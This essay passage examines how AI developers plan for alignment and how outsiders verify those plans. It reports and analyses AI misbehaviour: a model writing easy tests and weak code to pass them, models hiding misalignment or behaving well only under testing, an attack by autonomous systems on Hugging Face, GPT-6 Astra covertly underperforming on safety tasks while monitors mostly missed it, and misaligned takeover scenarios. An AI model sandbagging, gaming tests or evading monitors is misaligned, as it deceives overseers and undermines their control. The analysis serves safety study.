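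One such case is a very rapid rise in capability, which leaves no time for a second try. Another is a model that deliberately hides its misalignment. Sometimes nothing is hidden, but people don't know what to ask. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI system to design a cheap, simple fusion generator. The design works, but nobody thinks to ask whether it also makes it easy to build a bomb. He thinks training from human feedback makes such problems worse, because it rewards whatever looks good to people, including mistakes they can't see. He has since argued that the most likely path to disaster is AI "slop", poor work that people mistake for good work, rather than scheming AI. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* calls this plausible.

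Shah agrees that a model might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed at something worse, and that a developer's methods have to hold up when the model reaches that point. But he thinks developers can work on the underlying difficulties beforehand, such as how to judge work that is beyond their own abilities.

Some of DeepMind's research supports him. One method addresses two-step cheating, such as when a model writes easy tests and then poor code that passes them. In ordinary training, the reward for passing also reinforces writing the easy tests. DeepMind's researchers instead rewarded each step separately, according to how useful an overseer expected it to be. The model then gains nothing by writing easy tests, so the method works even if the overseer would never have noticed the cheating. But the model also gets no reward for a brilliant step that the overseer doesn't understand.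 When Shah described this work, companies had only recently begun to train models on long sequences of actions, so DeepMind had developed the method before it knew how much it would be needed.

But this covers only one kind of cheating, which people had already thought of, and it would not have prompted anyone to ask about the bomb. Shah also said that success with current models is not much evidence about the problems that worry him, which those models aren't yet capable enough to have. A team can't learn from mistakes its models can't yet make, so it has to study imitations, such as models that researchers have deliberately misaligned, and hope they are close enough to the real thing.

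### If progress jumps

Mowshowitz wanted DeepMind to have a plan in case progress jumps after all. DeepMind concedes in its paper that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, the company would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

Shah thinks a large jump in capability is unlikely because AI has developed smoothly so far, and DeepMind leaves a safety margin for smaller jumps. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 100 on some test, and DeepMind sets its alarm at 80. If scores rise by no more than 5 points between tests, a model that scores 79 will score at most 84 next time, so DeepMind will be warned before the model reaches 100. A rise of 25 points would take the model from 79 to 104 with no earlier warning.

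Shah applies the continuity assumption only to a model's capabilities, so it helps DeepMind forecast how capable its next model will be but not how well aligned. What a model is inclined to do could change a lot from one model to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. If a developer's safety argument depends on a model not being malicious, Shah thinks the developer does have to test each new model before release.

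DeepMind could partly meet Mowshowitz's demand with little effort. It could write down the scores it expects from each new model and promise to stop and investigate if the model exceeded them by a stated amount. This would require no knowledge of superintelligence, and it would test the assumption that the whole approach depends on. It would also help DeepMind avoid recognising a significant acceleration only afterwards, as Anthropic did.

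### Running a lab like a nuclear plant

David Robinson objected to trial and error itself when he resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he described how OpenAI looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

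Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his view that these plants use layers of backup and slow, careful planning to keep one person's mistake from leading to disaster. Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do".

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses or holds back models when it needs to. It had done so that week, shelving a launch after the model failed its safety tests.

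A more general reply is that nuclear engineers understand reactors much better than anybody understands AI models. They can list the ways a pump might fail and work out what would happen next. They learned some of this from accidents, such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which led American plants to overhaul operator training. An AI developer could not write an equally good safety plan just by taking longer. But this doesn't defeat Robinson's argument, because layers of backup are especially useful when people don't understand a system well, and poor understanding is also a reason to go slower.

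DeepMind's method tries to anticipate problems before they cause harm, so it is not quite the trial and error that Robinson criticised. It also has a second line of defence in case the first fails. Yet Shah opposes a general rule requiring developers to finish testing for dangerous capabilities before each launch. Companies want to launch quickly, so he thinks such a rule pushes them to make the tests faster rather than better. He would rather rely on recent tests of an earlier model, plus the safety margin. At a well-run nuclear plant, operators would delay the schedule until the test was done. Shah is realistic about how AI companies behave, but Robinson wants to change that behaviour.

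### How DeepMind's approach has changed

DeepMind's approach has become more systematic since 2024. In August 2024 its safety team listed its main bets as amplified oversight, tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, but admitted that these did not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing the risks. The 2025 paper fitted all three into a larger plan. Tests for dangerous capabilities became part of the strategy against misuse, amplified oversight became part of the first line of defence against misalignment, and interpretability was meant to strengthen the other methods. Mintzberg would probably have called this strategic programming, since much of the work came before the plan.

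The team also scaled back some work. In March 2025 its interpretability researchers reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. A much simpler method had done better at spotting harmful requests, so they gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

By December 2025 Shah could describe the second line of defence in more detail than the paper had, and he said the team's thinking had been less developed when it wrote the paper. He suggested giving each AI agent its own identity on the company's systems, separate from that of the employee it works for, and far fewer permissions than the employee has. The agent would have to request each additional permission and give its reason in writing, so that if it lied, investigators could more easily show this later. A monitor would read the agent's reasoning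 and pass the most suspicious cases to people. Shah's posts from 2026 include a "GDM AI Control Roadmap", where GDM stands for Google DeepMind and control means limiting the harm a misaligned model could do. This fits his side of the earlier argument, because controlling agents a company already uses is a much nearer problem than superintelligence.

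## How outsiders hold a developer to its published plan

Rohin Shah can ask his colleagues at DeepMind whether the company's AI agents have the limited permissions he recommends. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes, unless it gives someone access to check.

Outsiders can hold a company to its plan only if four conditions are met. The company must have made a claim specific enough to be proven false, and there must be evidence that would show that it was false. An independent observer must have access to that evidence, and the company must face some consequence if the claim is false.

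A restaurant, for example, might promise to keep its fridge below 5°C. A thermometer logs the temperature, an inspector reads the log, and the council can close the kitchen. If the restaurant had promised only "fresh food", the inspector would have no figure to check the log against. Without the log, the inspector would know only whether the fridge was cold on the day of the visit. Nobody outside the kitchen would read the log if there were no inspector, and the owner could ignore a bad reading if the council could not close the kitchen.

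A company faces consequences for a broken promise only if several conditions all hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a 90% chance that the promise is specific enough to check, a 90% chance that evidence of the breach exists, a 20% chance that an outsider sees it and a 50% chance that anything happens as a result. The company then has about an 8% chance of facing consequences. Perfecting the wording would raise this to 9%, while doubling the chance that an outsider sees the evidence would raise it to 16%.

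### A vague promise and a dated one

Jakub Pachocki's promise that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed" is too vague to check, because OpenAI could keep scaling under almost any circumstances without contradicting him. Even an evaluator with complete access would have no specific commitment to compare the evidence with.

Anthropic's goal of monitoring all critical AI development inside the company by January 1, 2027 is much better, because it has a date and a single critical project without monitoring would show that Anthropic had missed it. But Anthropic decides which development counts as critical, keeps the evidence in its own systems, and grades itself. GovAI notes that Anthropic says falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on the company, which is a consequence only if people find out. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for Superalignment had a number and a date,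 and the public learned of the shortfall only because employees talked to journalists.

### Grades from outside

Scorecards rely mostly on public evidence. For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Planning against loss of control comes under "existential safety", the weakest of the six categories. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in it, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. Panellists called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate", and one of them, the computer scientist David Krueger, said the lack of progress towards credible safety plans was "scandalous".

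The same companies did far better on sharing information. Anthropic got a B+, and OpenAI and DeepMind each got a B-. So a company can be fairly open and still fail to convince experts that it has a workable plan.

The grades are rough. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute averages the results and keeps individual grades confidential. A company with a D+ can read the panel's recommendations but can't work out which change would earn it a C. Four of the nine companies did not respond to the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so a careful company that discloses little may score as badly as a careless one. The institute is also a campaign group, which gives companies an easy excuse to dismiss a bad grade.

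Shah distrusts most scorecards, but he told 80,000 Hours that he wanted more scorecards like AI Lab Watch. Zach Stein-Perlman ran it by himself, reading companies' policies and safety reports sentence by sentence. Shah wasn't sure it was useful yet, but he thought it could be if companies came to accept it as fair, because they might then compete for the best score and advertise it.

Other researchers have measured whether companies kept particular promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored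 zero, so the public could not tell whether those eleven had kept that promise. They may still have protected their weights, since a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to thieves.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve have published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed those twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so the low scores partly reflect companies' failure to adopt what others already do.

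That study measured how good the frameworks were, so a company could score 8 per cent and still have kept its promise to publish one. Mistral and Z.ai had both signed but don't seem to have kept that promise. In July 2026, well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still advising both to publish a full framework. The promise was specific and anyone could check it, but there was no real consequence for missing it.

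### What METR saw at Anthropic

An outside reviewer can see evidence that a scorecard can't use. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The consequence for Anthropic was mild, but the company did work on its argument and prepare changes to the report. METR published its original review alongside an updated one and explained how they differed.

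METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

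The review, published on October 20, was fairly light, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic gave them company hardware and a place to work, and had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's work at the company took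 eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff. METR accepted no payment, although it got free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. One measurement, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times. Including other developers' models lowered this to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

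Readers could not check most of the evidence behind these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

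Anthropic's reason is a good one, since publishing instructions for faster AI research is unlikely to make AI safer. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts would be most useful in that situation. Redaction had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the evaluators noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to their conclusions.

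Access to a developer's private reports can show outsiders what its public wording leaves out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August report described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

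The sentence Anthropic published was true, but it left out how close the company was to a doubling, which readers needed to know because a doubling was the threshold in its policy. METR found this out because Anthropic gave it access, and METR has no right to further access if Anthropic refuses.

### Access at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems after details emerged of an attack by the company's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI announced on November 16 that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", with access to some internal models and training processes.

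Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. One assessor, Apollo Research, explained that if an OpenAI employee who wasn't on an approved list contacted its staff, the staff would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators have missed.

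OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can ask OpenAI for a statement about things they learn informally. This is a reasonable way to start a pilot, but it is hard to call it employee-like access, because most employees can talk to their colleagues without asking. Altman's phrase was specific enough for critics to notice the gap, which they could not have done if he had promised only "meaningful access".

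The rules about contact also mattered because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the month before. The Associated Press reported in October 2026, in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", that the company cited a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

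Outsiders can't settle whether OpenAI was in the right, because the investigation is OpenAI's own. A company needs rules about sensitive information, and a safety researcher can break them like anyone else. But even if OpenAI was fully in the right, a colleague who doesn't know what the rules allow may decide not to speak to an evaluator at all. California's law protects some safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't clearly cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

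Governments may soon rely less on companies' goodwill for access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has given developers of the most capable models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors would still have a reason to please the companies that hire them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and put government evaluators inside the companies.

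### What the law adds

Three sets of rules now turn safety frameworks into something more than promises.

| Rules | What a developer must publish | Must it follow the document? | Maximum fine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Yes | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, much as in California | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 2027 |
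| EU code of practice | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk | Yes, if it signs the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU's AI Act provides for the European fines. The code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, and companies that sign it give the full documents to the EU's AI Office.

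In California, the strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may rewrite their frameworks, but must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. They must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so officials see some evidence that the public does not. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must generally describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

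A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion, which could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. The American fines are too small to make a large company delay a valuable model. But a lawsuit could force it to hand over documents, and a public finding that it had ignored its own safety rules would probably cost it more than the fine.

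There has been little time for enforcement. An early accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, *Fortune* reported. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and was meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. The attorney general's office, which alone can sue for the penalty, would not say whether it was investigating.

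The law made a consequence possible in this case, and the dispute returned to whether the claim was clear. A court can enforce only what a developer wrote. These laws also apply much more to safety frameworks than to research plans. A developer that published a list of essential alignment problems and then quietly dropped half of them would probably not break any of the three laws, unless it had misled people about how it was managing catastrophic risk.

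### Why liability can make plans vaguer

A developer's lawyers can reduce the risk of a lawsuit over a published plan by putting less in it. GovAI notes that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its often-rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised this arrangement in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Calvin called the compliance document weaker than the policy and said it had no binding provisions on models used inside the company, while Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

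Anthropic might have removed ambitious goals from its policy if it could be taken to court for missing them, so keeping those goals in a separate document may preserve them. But this also makes the more ambitious document harder to enforce than the policy.

Google seems to have been cautious from the start. Shah told 80,000 Hours that critics had called its first safety framework weak because it never used the word "commit". He thought the omission made the framework a more accurate guide to what Google would do, and he trusts Google's statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Google is so "paranoid" about making them. Readers can rely more on such cautious statements but learn less from them, since a company that promises very little can easily keep its promises.

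Lawmakers could avoid some of this by deciding what a framework must contain. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. A company that does so voluntarily gives critics and prosecutors a number to use against it, a risk its vaguer competitors avoid. Requiring every company to state a number would remove that disadvantage. Shah would object that such rules are too crude, because people write them before seeing the evidence and companies find ways around them.

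### Work that only looks like safety

Shah also objects to the time that outsiders' requests take. He divides these requests into those that make AI safer and those that ask a company to sacrifice something to show that it cares, and he wants to refuse the second kind. In his example, a company boasts that it spent 1,000 hours studying a model, but it had hired contractors to do the work and ignored what they said. He worries that the more a company has to make such displays, the less candidly its safety staff can explain what they think matters.

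Mowshowitz complained that the safety report Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 3 Pro gave no figures for a cybersecurity test, even though the test was central to DeepMind's conclusion that the model had not reached a dangerous level. Shah answered that the test was good enough to support the decision but was still changing, so if DeepMind had published the details, it would have had to spend part of its next report explaining why the results were no longer comparable. He sees the report mainly as a formal record that the company has judged the model safe, and thinks detailed methods belong in research papers. When policy experts told him they valued such details, he asked whether they had read the relevant paper, and usually they had never heard of it.

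The missing test is a bad example of signalling, though the point is fair about some readers. DeepMind relied on the test to decide that the model was safe, so an outsider would need to see it to check that decision. Publishing provisional figures with a warning that the method would change might have taken a few paragraphs.

Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Shah, replied more generally that many critics accept that today's models are safe enough to sell. They care about how a company will behave when its models are dangerous, and they can judge that only by its present conduct. If it is evasive when little is at stake, they have no reason to expect candour later. Shah accepted the principle but wanted people to look at conduct that matters in itself, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, reports the results to governments and plans for future problems.

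Most outsiders can't tell which conduct matters, so Shah would leave the judgment to expert auditors. When Wiblin compared this to the way central banks supervise commercial banks, Shah said it was almost exactly the model he wanted. Bank supervisors, however, have a legal right to see a bank's books and can order it to change what it is doing, powers that METR and OpenAI's assessors lack.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on training from human feedback, also wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He had just joined the board's safety committee, and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices. He thought developers could slow down when necessary and share evidence about the risks and about how well their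 safeguards work.

A company judged by its behaviour gets no credit for good intentions or for having a respected researcher on its board. But behaviour is hard to judge without something to compare it with. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had stopped in time or weeks too late, because it had never published its conditions for stopping.

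## Revising a strategy when evidence surprises

A developer that publishes its conditions for stopping gives outsiders something to judge it by, and writing them down can also help the developer. A team that has spent two years on a method can usually find a reason to discount a bad result. This is harder if its members agreed before the experiment which result would make them change their approach. Army and business planners have developed ways to build such agreements into a plan.

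### Planning for the plan to be wrong

The US Army used to plan for a single most likely future, projected from current trends. This was reasonable during the Cold War but not once the Soviet Union began to collapse. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder et al., 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the Army to use instead.

Planners list the assumptions that an existing plan depends on. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change the plan significantly were it false. The planners ask which important assumptions could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. For each one, they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that would clearly show the assumption weakening. They also choose actions to take in advance, either to make the failure less likely (shaping actions) or to prepare for it (hedging actions). People planning a picnic, for example,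 can't prevent rain, but they can hedge against it by clearing a space indoors beforehand.

One of the Army's assumptions was that its long-range weapons would stay effective. A signpost for the failure of this assumption was a demonstration of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth. The Army could expect some warning, because the time from a demonstration to a working weapon is fairly predictable. A signpost was much harder to choose for the assumption that the Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. Workshop participants tried hard but could not name a single event that would clearly show this assumption had failed.

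The oil company Shell had more luck with a political signpost. It was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices could fall sharply if relations with the Soviet Union improved and Europe dropped its informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore listed people who might lead a Soviet reform movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his adviser. Shell had meanwhile worked to cut the platform's cost and had refused to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. This success story was also picked in hindsight, but Shell at least prepared before it knew the result.

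Waiting for the signpost is sometimes a mistake. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning the signpost would give, and how long the response would take. Suppose a developer needs 30 months to replace a safeguard and expects 12 months' warning before it fails. To finish in time, the developer would have to start 18 months before the warning. Since it doesn't know when the warning will come, it should seriously consider starting now.

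A signpost also has to be hard to fake. The Army worried about enemies who would deliberately mislead it, and an alignment team similarly worries about a model that detects a test and behaves well only until the test ends.

Dewar and colleagues admit that no one can prove in the short term that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, and call it a success on that basis. But PERT, the method that made the Polaris programme famous, would have passed the same test.

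### Working backwards from the result

Assumption-based planning works best on a mature plan. In 1995 Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan published discovery-driven planning, a method for new ventures in which people know very little. MacMillan later told Knowledge at Wharton that a company launching something in uncertain times needs "to know from the start that the plan is wrong".

The planner begins with the result the venture needs and works backwards to what would have to be true. *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives* does this for a toy shop that has to sell 20,000 toys a year at $25 each. If each buyer takes two toys, the owner needs 10,000 buyers. If they all come in the eight weeks before the holidays, and one visitor in five buys something, he needs 6,250 visitors a week, or nearly 900 a day, in a shop of 3,100 square feet. Before signing a lease, he can stand outside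 on a Saturday and count the people walking past.

The company lists its assumptions and spends money in stages, each of which must test some of them. Rita McGrath describes the aim as learning as much as possible for the least money, and stopping a bad project while that is still cheap. She and MacMillan used Euro Disney as a warning. Disney had assumed visitors would stay in its hotels for four days, as they did at its larger American resort, but on average they stayed for two. McGrath (2015) contrasts testing assumptions with the usual practice of trying to prove the original projections right, in *July 2015 Newsletter*.

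This is close to what Camuffo and colleagues taught founders to do, so their trials offer some indirect support for it. An alignment team could use both methods, working backwards to find out what a new approach requires and adding signposts once the approach becomes a plan.

### Plans with branches

Some people have written several plans and tried to say when each would apply. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts plans by how much the people in charge are willing to do about misalignment. In Plan A, countries agree to slow down together. In Plan B, the US government acts forcefully without such an agreement. In Plan C, a responsible company is ahead of its rivals and uses its lead to work on safety. In Plan D, the leading company won't slow down and its safety staff do what they can.

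AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, describes a version of Plan A year by year, as a recommendation and not a forecast. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that *AI 2040*'s authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance and Plan D a 25 to 50 per cent chance.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and later pause AI development at about the level of the most capable people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they then use the AI systems they have for about ten years to solve alignment and other problems. They hand over more power only when they are very certain that the systems are aligned. But they can't wait forever, because the agreement could collapse or somebody could build a dangerous system on hidden chips. The plan therefore gives reasons both to continue and to wait, but nobody can measure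 whether they are "very certain".

A supplement to *AI 2040* sets out an alignment roadmap for Plan C. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company in this plan is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. It prepares until AI triples the labour going into AI research, then works much harder on limiting the damage a misaligned model could do and on getting useful safety research out of its models. It pauses when its models could do all the remaining safety research if they were aligned. It could instead pause earlier, when it might lose control of more capable models, but the roadmap generally advises accepting some of that risk to leave more time later for making it safe to hand decisions over to AI. The company may also delay the pause if better control lets it get more useful work from more capable models. The roadmap says that the most likely outcome of Plan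 C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

The roadmap also covers what to do if its own methods fail. If the company knows a method has failed, or can't improve it fast enough, it should give up the objective or switch to methods it has strong independent reasons to trust. If it catches a deployed model working against it, it should reconsider how it uses the model, tell the public, keep records that would convince a sceptic, and press for Plan A. If a method fails and nobody notices, no branch of the plan will help, although other defences might.

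In the version of Sam Bowman's bumpers strategy on Anthropic's alignment blog, a developer that keeps failing in consistent ways should likewise change its plans and explain as well as it can why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

| Plan | What would change the course | Whether anyone could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans A to D | How far governments and the leading company are willing to go | Partly, through laws and agreements, but with no exact point for switching |
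| *AI 2040*, Plan A | AI reaches the level of the most capable people, then people become very certain it is aligned | Testers could measure the first but not yet the second |
| Alignment roadmap | AI triples research labour, becomes able to do safety research, or is caught working against the company | Mostly from inside the company |
| Bumpers | Repeated failures of the same kind | Yes, but Bowman gives no number |

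The roadmap has the best switching conditions of the four, but its pause point is hard to identify. A company would have to know whether its models could do good safety research if they were aligned, even though they may not be aligned and nobody agrees on how to measure good safety research. Another proposal, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), usefully specifies that technical staff, as well as leaders, could trigger an emergency pause.

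### Can AI judge alignment research?

Since 2022, OpenAI has relied on the idea that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. If these systems also choose what to work on, they must be able to tell good research proposals from bad ones. The assumption that they can is important in Dewar's sense, and several groups published evidence about it in 2026.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model write safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude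 Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

With only 92 pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92), or about 5.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. This excludes the human figure of 77% (itself an estimate) but barely separates the model from chance. Selecting the best model also biases the score upward. If ten models had guessed independently at random, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one scored 60% or more.

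Suppose a research head compares eight proposals in a knockout tournament, so the best one has to win three comparisons. If each comparison is as easy as a typical TASTE pair, a model that judges 60% of pairs correctly will pick the best proposal with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. That is better than the 12.5% chance from flipping coins, but the model would still miss the best proposal nearly four times out of five. A judge who is right 77% of the time would pick it about 46% of the time.

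There are reasons to judge the models less harshly. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent (interval roughly 58 to 80 per cent) on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, which is clearly better than chance and not clearly worse than people. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model also had too little opportunity to think. Agreement among the researchers was only 53 per cent before the discussions and the filtering for confidence. Nobody carried out the projects, so the study measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right.

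Newer models did not do better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below chance and two other new models scored near chance ("GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE"). Astra's score could easily be bad luck, but the rerun doesn't support the hope that judgment will improve automatically as models become more capable.

AI systems did much better at work with measurable results. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could learn which ideas worked by running experiments, so they did not need good taste.

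OpenAI's report "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", published on November 4, found that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap, so a developer can't assume that a result from one model will hold for the next.

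### What a plan would have said

Suppose a developer had written three rules in January 2026, before any of these results. Under the first, people choose the research projects until the lower end of a model's 95% interval on a test like TASTE is above 70%. The second allows AI agents to run projects whose results anyone can measure. Under the third, if a model does worse on safety work than on matched non-safety work, nobody relies on its safety research until people have reproduced it.

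In August, the developer would have kept people in charge of choosing projects under the first rule and given agents more of the measurable work under the second. The November rerun would have changed nothing, except to give the developer a reason to train more human reviewers instead of waiting for a better model. OpenAI's result would have triggered the third rule, at least for GPT-6 Astra. The developer would have kept automating its alignment research, but more narrowly, and postponed any date for handing over the choice of projects.

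Writing the rules would also have shown that TASTE is too small to justify handing over the decision, however good the model. A model exactly as good as the human researchers would score about 77% on 92 pairs, with an interval from 68% to 86%, and would fail the first rule. With 400 pairs, the interval would run from 73% to 81% and the model would pass. Larger tests are possible in machine learning generally. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals taken from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. A developer that had worked backwards from the decision it wanted to make could have asked for a bigger safety test from the start.

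Without written rules, people can interpret the same results however they like. An optimist would cite the ten failures, while a pessimist would cite the 60% score. The rules are crude, and the 70% threshold is arbitrary. A sensible manager might override the rules but would then have to explain why.

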